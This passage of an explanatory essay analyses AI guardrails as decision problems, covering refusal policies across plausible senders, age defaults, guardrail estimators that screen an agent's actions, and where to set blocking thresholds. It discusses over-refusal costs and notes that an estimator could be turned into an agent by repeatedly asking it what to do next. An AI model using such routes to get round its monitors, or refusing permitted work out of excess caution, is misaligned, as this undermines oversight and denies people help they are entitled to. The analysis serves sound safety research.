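AI assistants also have to act without knowing who is using them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and consider which response would be best across all of them. It adds that some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little harm.

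Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, and one of them intends to hurt someone. A full answer is worth 1 unit to each of the other 999. A partial answer keeps 80% of that value but gives the person who means harm only 5% of the help a full answer would. The table shows total benefit minus harm.

| Harm that a full answer would add | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 989 | 799 | 0 |
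| 1,000 | −1 | 749 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −99,001 | −4,201 | 0 |

The most likely sender is harmless in every row, so a modal rule would always give the full answer. The best response depends on how much harm the answer would add, which may be little if the information is easy to find elsewhere. It also depends on the setting, because a question about lethal doses comes from a different mix of people on a hospital's internal system than on a public website. The constitution also has a few absolute prohibitions, which work like the cap on disaster in the missile example.

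OpenAI applies similar reasoning to users' ages in ChatGPT. It estimates whether someone is under 18 and defaults to the teenage experience when it is unsure. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 15% chance of being under 18. The default restricts 850 adults to protect 150 teenagers. If correct choices do no harm, this is worthwhile when giving a teenager the adult version is more than 5.7 times as bad as restricting an adult. Adults can lift the restrictions by proving their age, for instance with a selfie, though some people will reasonably object to giving a company a picture of their face. If this option reduces the average burden on an adult by 70%, the break-even ratio falls to 1.7.

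These burdens fall mostly on people who neither pose nor face the danger. A nurse with a legitimate question may get a vaguer answer because of what a stranger might do with it, and adults whose habits resemble a teenager's will face age checks more often than others. A company may also weigh the errors differently from its users, since a harmed teenager is more likely than an annoyed adult to lead to lawsuits and headlines. As with a bank's fraud filter, the policy can also change who uses the system, and an assistant known for answering dangerous questions will attract more people who mean harm.

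### Acting to learn, defining harm and moving the threshold

An estimator may need to act to make good estimates. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from one of its theorems that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is. In drug development, for example, researchers eventually have to give a new drug to someone. The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI handles this with a separate generator that suggests informative experiments, which the guardrail screens before humans run them. LawZero's *Research* page describes the same division, with a neutral estimator checking a creative generator. This seems workable as long as the decision to run an experiment takes into account the harm it might do. But anyone could still turn the estimator into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing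 it.

The same critique uses three other theorems to conclude that guardrails that filter prompts cannot reliably block every harmful prompt, but this does not show how many they would miss in practice. The critique also points to a problem with Bengio and colleagues' requirement that a guardrail be at least as capable as the system it monitors. If such an estimator exists, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted system. One possible reason is that checking a plan can be easier than inventing one, but requiring equal capability gives up much of that advantage.

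Every guardrail also needs a definition of harm. The 2026 paper leaves this to the designer, and acknowledges that a definition without loopholes that a system could find would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. Averaging over several readings of a rule helps with ambiguous wording but not with a harm that none of the readings covers. Blocking an action that violates any plausible reading is more cautious, but each extra reading can only increase the number of blocked actions. The paper's analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which would be wrong for the patient with a 15% chance of an emergency.

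Even with a good definition and a good estimator, someone has to set the threshold. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, and a calibrated guardrail assigns a 0.1% chance of harm to 9,000 of them, a 2% chance to 900 and a 20% chance to 100.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Actions blocked | Expected harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 100 | 27 |
| 25% | 3 | 0 | 47 |

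Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% removes 90% of the interruptions that customers complain about, but triples the harm. The company sees the drop in interruptions immediately, while the added harm may take months to appear and may fall on other people. Companies face strong pressure to make this trade. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that OpenAI, Google and others are investing heavily in agents that could do practically any job. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still favor such agents for the prospect of quick profits and lower costs, and says that a technical solution also needs strong governance.

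Separation does not remove this pressure, and it may make giving in easier, because changing one number is simpler than retraining a model. But it leaves better evidence, because an auditor could use the guardrail's logged probabilities to calculate that the change from 1% to 5% was expected to allow 18 more harmful actions. A record of only "allow" and "block" would not show this.
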